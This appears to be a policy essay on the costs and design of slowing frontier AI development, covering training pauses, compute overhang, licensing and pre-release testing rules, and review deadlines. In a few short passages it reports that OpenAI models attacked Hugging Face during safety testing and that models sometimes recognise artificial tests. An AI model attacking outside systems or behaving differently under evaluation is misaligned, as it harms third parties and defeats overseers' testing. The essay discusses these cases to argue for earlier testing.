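*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the call for a slowdown the same day. Parekh adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the list of supporters. Altman also promised access for outside evaluators, which is easier to give than a slower schedule. SpaceX had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rents chips from it.

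Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, telling developers to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia would lose sales in almost any serious pause. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power at Anthropic. At the end of September, the White House reached a voluntary agreement with the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

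### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. He still considered pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he argued that developers needed to slow down. He also gave details of Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model. Constantin reports that the company had moved the start from November to January at the earliest. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident had prompted the delay.

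Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer with 27% of the market would lose about 21% of that share if it released nothing for six weeks. Anthropic's loss should be smaller, because it can keep improving and selling models it has already trained.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait need not leave chips idle, because the company can use the new model for safety work and can presumably continue other research with its older models. The wait does slow progress, which matters most if rivals do not wait too.

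Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports some of the proposed rules but objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. He argues that the company pushes others to race by racing to stay in the lead, and that its own safety standards are still far too low. A six-week delay does not resolve this objection. It is short compared with US developers' lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most.

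### Has the industry spent too much to stop?

Many people doubt that any government could stop an industry that has already invested so much. Berkowitz finds it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with this much money at stake, especially if they can't be sure competitors will do the same. In January 2026 Amodei called the money to be made from AI a "trap" that made it very hard for civilisation to impose any restraint, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

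But Amodei was describing the trillions of dollars a year that AI might earn in future. Companies would want that money even if they rented every chip by the hour and had no debt. The money they have already spent is a sunk cost, so it is not in itself a reason to continue.

Past investment makes a pause harder politically, because lenders, shareholders, suppliers and workers would lose from one and can lobby against it. Their number is growing as developers sign more contracts and, in Anthropic's case, sell shares to the public. A government that waits another year will probably face stronger opposition to a pause.

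These groups do not all have the same interests, however. Cloud companies that already own large fleets might gain from a pause on making chips, while Nvidia would fight it. A training pause would worry neoclouds and developers with long contracts. Google would have less to fear because it has plenty of cash and other uses for its chips.

A government could also compensate some of those who would lose money in a pause. Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If 73% of that went on research and other work besides serving customers, as in the first half of the year, covering that share would cost about $29 billion a year. Compensating every developer would cost several times as much. The $29 billion is small next to the more than $700 billion that the four largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026, but taxpayers might well object to bailing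 out some of the most valuable companies in the world.

Investors did not treat Anthropic's own six-week delay as a disaster. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. One morning is weak evidence, though, and shareholders may have liked the idea of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

Past investment probably makes a long pause on training much harder, but it does not make every pause impossible. Fear of being overtaken looks like the bigger obstacle. Anthropic cited this fear when it dropped its pledge, almost nine months before its share sale, and once someone proposed that everyone slow down, several of its competitors said they wanted to.

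### Would stockpiled chips cause a jump?

Opponents of a pause also argue that if companies kept buying chips while training stopped, they could train a far larger model as soon as the pause ended, and capabilities would jump with little warning. This unused capacity is usually called a compute overhang. In the February 2023 OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman favoured reaching advanced AI sooner, partly because this would leave less of an overhang.

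A company could stockpile chips during a pause, despite the objection that they lose value too fast, by using them to serve customers and moving them to training afterwards. It would then give up some of the income from those customers. Leaving the chips unused would be expensive. At the A100's rate of decline, $1 billion of chips would lose about $470 million of their value in two years.

A two-year-old chip may be worth less than it was when new, but it is just as fast. It uses more electricity than a newer chip for the same work, and a large cluster of older chips has more interruptions, but a developer in a hurry might accept both drawbacks.

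The size of the jump would depend mostly on how many chips manufacturers made during the pause. The table shows total computing power after a two-year pause on frontier training, using invented growth rates.

| Chip production during the pause | Computing power after two years |
|---|---|
| Total computing power doubles every year | 4 times the starting level |
| Total grows by 40% a year because demand is weaker | 2 times |
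| Production stops and 0.8% of chips fail each year | 0.98 times |

In the first case, developers could train a model with four times as much computing power as before. Three quarters of that power would come from chips installed during the pause, so ageing would barely limit the jump. Developers would have no more computing power than they would have had without a pause, but society would have to adjust to two years of growth at once.

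The second case seems more likely for a long pause, because a ban on frontier training would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips. A short pause would be closer to the first case. Anthropic arranges its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so chips that developers had already ordered would keep arriving for at least a year.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had leapt ahead after their progress had been held back. He found no clear examples, which is some evidence that AI would not leap ahead after a pause either. AI could be different, because developers can copy a better training method to thousands of chips almost immediately. They could also keep finding such methods in small experiments during the pause, so the jump could be larger than we would expect from the number of chips alone.

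Governments could reduce the danger by ending a pause gradually. If computing power had grown fourfold during the pause, they could let the largest permitted training run double immediately and double again a year later. They would have to keep monitoring the chips, and developers with unused capacity would press governments to raise the limit faster.

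## How licensing and required testing could limit the cost of delay

Governments could also regulate releases one model at a time. Under a licensing rule, a developer would need official approval before releasing a model. Under a testing rule, it would have to let an outside party test the model first, but might not need approval afterwards. As with a pause on releases, most chips would stay busy under either rule, and the main cost would be missed sales.

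### Where the time goes

A licensing process starts when the developer provides access to the model and documents about its risks. Government staff or approved outside testers examine the model, and officials then approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the testers find a problem, the developer has to fix it and let them check again.

If a rule required four weeks of outside testing, a developer that already allows one week would lose only three more. Time in a queue is harder to justify, because it delays the model without making anyone safer. Queues are likely if the agency has only enough staff for an average month and rivals release models close together, as Anthropic's record on OpenRouter suggests they sometimes do.

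A fixed-length review delays each release but does not necessarily reduce the number of releases. With a 30-day review, a developer that finishes a model every three months could still release one every three months, each 30 days later than it otherwise would.

### Why an open-ended review costs more

The hypothetical developer with 100,000 rented chips loses $64.8 million in income for each month its new model is delayed, or about $2.2 million a day. Suppose it needs a week to clear 20,000 chips for the launch, and leaving them idle that week costs $8.4 million. If the review always takes 30 days, the developer can clear the chips in the last week of the review.

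Suppose instead that the review is equally likely to end on any day from the 10th to the 50th. The average is still 30 days, but the developer must choose whether to have the chips ready on day 10 or free them from other work only after approval.

| Review and plan | Income lost | Cost of idle chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 days | $64.8 million | $8.4 million | $73.2 million |
| 10–50 days, chips ready on day 10 | $64.8 million | $32.4 million | $97.2 million |
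| 10–50 days, chips cleared after approval | $79.9 million | $8.4 million | $88.3 million |

The best compromise is to start clearing the chips around day 30 if approval has not come by then. That still costs about $11 million more than the fixed review.

Uncertainty about how long a review will take is more dangerous for a developer that is short of money. The hypothetical developer that started with $9 billion in cash could survive a delay of one month but not two. It could plan around a review that always took a month, but one that averaged a month and ranged from a few days to two months could ruin it.

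### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code recommends giving both internal and external evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. Evaluators should also get enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

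The code lets developers release a model without official approval. A developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on sale, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The code therefore delays release by about four weeks if all the testing happens at the end, and possibly not at all if it happens during training.

### The US order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", a group meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later than these partners, so the total wait could be longer than 30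 days.

An earlier draft of the executive order asked for up to 90 days, and industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Under the earlier assumptions about market growth and competition, if rivals did not wait, a model that would have earned $100 million in its first week would lose about $400 million of sales from a 30-day delay and about $1 billion from a 90-day delay.

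By its own terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. OpenAI soon agreed to take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

Developers then had to wait for the details. In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing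 system and asks who has been able to see the framework. Companies that have not seen it can't plan for it, which is costly for the same reason as an open-ended review.

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside body to catch mistakes, and proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The paper acknowledges that this would add time, but describes the delay as manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

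The White House issued a second executive order alongside its September agreement with the AI industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented both as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors who follow a model throughout its development need not delay its release much.

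### Bills before Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Department of Energy before they reached the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

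*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Independent organisations would assess each advanced model, and the developer could not release it without approval. If the assessment took the EU's 20 business days and officials took another 10 to decide, a finished model would wait six weeks. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

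The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. According to a summary from her office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks by the day of release, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill.

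| Rule or proposal | Status | Time it could add |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In force for developers that sign it | Up to about four weeks for a 20-day test |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, officially voluntary | Up to 30 days, plus any gap between trusted partners and the public |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Bill, since revised | Little, unless a court blocks the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The length of the government's tests, some of them during development |
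| MONITOR Act | Bill | The length of the assessment and the official decision |

### Deciding which models need a review

A developer can plan for a review only if it knows that its model will need one. Rules based on the computing power used in training can help it find out in advance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that developers can estimate this amount before training starts and regulators can check it afterwards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*.

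But computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet o1 scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, and the usual count of the small model's training computing power leaves out what was used to train the large one.

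The US order uses measured hacking ability instead. This tracks the danger more directly, but a developer may not learn that its model has crossed the threshold until late in training. The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask about models still under development. A regulator could also combine the two methods, using computing power to decide which developers must book a review and early tests to decide how thorough it should be.

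### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that testing only before public release comes too late, because a capable and misaligned model could cause harm during training or the developer's own tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, as Axios reports. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026, which supports his argument.

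Hobbhahn argues for earlier testing on safety grounds, but it would also save time. If testers did 15 of their 20 business days of work during training and the other five on the finished model, the wait would fall from four weeks to one. For the model that would earn $100 million in its first week, missed sales would fall from about $370 million to about $100 million.

An unfinished model may change after testers have seen it. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 shows how much further training can improve a model, so testers would still need to repeat the most important tests on the final weights. Giving testers access to valuable unfinished models would also give thieves another way to steal them.

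### Deadlines

A fixed deadline lets a developer plan its launch, but testers may run out of time. If the model then gets automatic approval, a developer gains by answering questions slowly. If the agency can extend the review freely, the developer can't rely on the deadline. One compromise is to pause the review period only while the agency waits for information from the developer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since the 1990s. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis, but deadlines could plausibly lead to unsafe approvals, particularly at an AI regulator with few experienced testers. Hiring more staff would reduce this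 risk more than loosening the deadline would.

### The same wait for everyone

A rule could make every developer wait the same number of days before releasing a model. According to the OpenRouter estimates, a developer with 27% of the market would lose about 16% of its share if it alone released nothing for 30 days, but only about 4% if all proprietary developers waited too. Because the wait would be fixed, the developer would also gain nothing by persuading testers to hurry.

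A waiting period that is the same for every release can be too long for a small update and too short for a model with dangerous new abilities. Developers might respond by combining several updates into one large release, which would be harder to test. A regulator could instead set two or three fixed waiting periods for different levels of risk and tell the developer early which one applied.

Some of the rush might shift to the period before submission. If the review period starts when a developer submits its model, the developer can still get ahead by cutting its own tests and submitting sooner. To prevent this, the regulator would have to reject models submitted without adequate test results.

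### Releasing a model in stages

If a developer is allowed to sell its model to a limited group during a review, it can still earn some money. If that group accounted for a fifth of sales, a four-week wait for everyone else would cost about $300 million instead of $370 million. This staged release could also improve safety testing, because models sometimes recognise artificial tests, and real customers may reveal behaviour that testers miss.

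However, those customers use the model before testers have finished, and one of them could misuse it or let someone steal access. Early access to a powerful model also gives a company an advantage over its competitors, so the choice of customers needs clear rules. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the US order has no public criteria for trusted partners, and wants NIST, the government's standards agency, to publish some.

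### Computing power for testers

Testers could finish sooner if developers had to give them enough computing power. Raising the limit in the earlier example from 100,000 tokens a minute to a million would cut the time needed for ten large attempts at AISI's simulated network attack from almost seven days to about 17 hours.

This would be cheap for a large developer. Reserving 1,000 chips for four weeks at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $1.7 million, which is small compared with the sales it might save. It would reduce safety only slightly, though faster access would let a thief or a misbehaving model do more damage before anyone noticed. It would not speed up work that depends on people, such as designing new tests or investigating a surprising result.

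### What happened with medicines

Drug companies have long had to test their products before selling them, and the delay affects what they choose to develop. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Companies usually file before clinical trials begin, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied this effect in cancer research. Trials tend to take longer for patients with early-stage cancer, because these patients usually live longer and researchers need more time to see whether a drug extends survival. The paper found that companies ran fewer trials for the kinds and stages of cancer with longer survival times.

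Companies might also see less demand for new drugs where patients already do well, but two comparisons make it more likely that the delay itself discouraged investment. The pattern was weaker for publicly funded trials, which depend less on patents. It disappeared for blood cancers, where researchers can often use an earlier sign of success, such as blood counts, instead of waiting to measure survival. The economists estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

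One remedy is to give back the patent time that testing uses up. US law already does this in part. A company can recover half of the time spent on trials and all of the time spent on the official review. The extension can't exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of protection after approval. The table's figures are for a company that files for its patent on the day trials begin and whose review takes one year.

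| Length of trials | Protection left without the extension | Protection left with it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 13 years | 14 years |
| 12 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| 18 years | 1 year | 6 years |

The extension only partly closes the gap. The economists also considered starting protection when a drug goes on sale, which would remove the penalty for long trials.

This remedy would not work well for AI, because a government could restore a model's lost time only by holding back its rivals. The closest equivalent is to make all developers wait. A month's delay also uses up a much larger share of a frontier model's commercial life than of a 20-year patent. And a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer keeps replacing its models and can use what it learned from a delayed model in the next one.

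If unfamiliar designs needed much longer reviews than small updates, developers might avoid them, even designs that would be safer. Faster tests could help, as they did for blood cancers, but only if passing them predicts safe behaviour. AI testers have less evidence of this than cancer researchers have for many of their faster tests.

### Suspending payments during a review

A computing contract could let a developer stop paying for chips that stand idle because of a required review. For the developer with 100,000 chips, this would save up to $36 million a month on the 20,000 chips reserved for the launch. The developer should keep paying for the other 80,000, which are doing useful work. The clause would not replace the $64.8 million of lost income, so it would mainly help a developer that might run out of cash.

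The chips' owner would want something in return, but the price looks low. If the owner received no rent on a fifth of the chips for 30 days a year, it would lose about 1.6% of its rent and could make up for it by charging $2.54 an hour instead of $2.50. An owner with debts could still struggle during the month when that rent went unpaid. With the three-year loans in the earlier example, repayments on 20,000 H100s come to about $19 million a month.

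The contract could instead move the missed month, and the payment for it, to the end. But if rents fell by 20% a year, a developer with a five-year contract would then pay $2.50 an hour for chips when the market rate was $0.82.

Developers could also abuse suspended payments. A developer with weak sales and too many chips might submit a model early, or answer the testers slowly, to avoid paying rent. Limiting the suspension to the official length of the review would discourage this, which is another reason to have a fixed deadline.

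### Would reviews favour rich companies?

A company with plenty of cash can wait more easily than a new one and can afford lawyers and staff to deal with the regulator. A rule can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, training that would cost about $160 million on H100s at $2.35 an hour. But only developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years had to hire an independent verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of such developers at about five.

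Exemptions for small companies do not help OpenAI, which is one of the largest developers but has much less money to spare than Google. They also leave gaps, since a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply by training it on a larger model's outputs. Public rules and equal deadlines would help smaller companies without creating such gaps, whereas a secret framework favours companies that already have good contacts in government.

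### Would releases move abroad?

Trump postponed signing the June order because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). But a developer gains little by moving abroad if the rule applies to every model sold in the United States, because it would have to give up American customers to avoid the review.

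Open-weight models are a harder problem, because anyone can download them from abroad. A short review would put American developers only slightly further behind such models, but one lasting many months could drive customers to them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a slow licensing system than against one with a 30-day review.

### Models used only inside the company

A release licence, like a pause on releases, would not stop a developer from using an unapproved model for its own research, and a long review would give the developer more time to do so.

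Some proposals try to deal with this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to track how well AI systems can develop new ones. The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring tests before internal use and letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve.

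Requiring tests before internal use would address the danger Hobbhahn describes better than a release licence would, but waiting for the tests would delay research as well as sales. This protection is some way off. Hashim and colleagues note that even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
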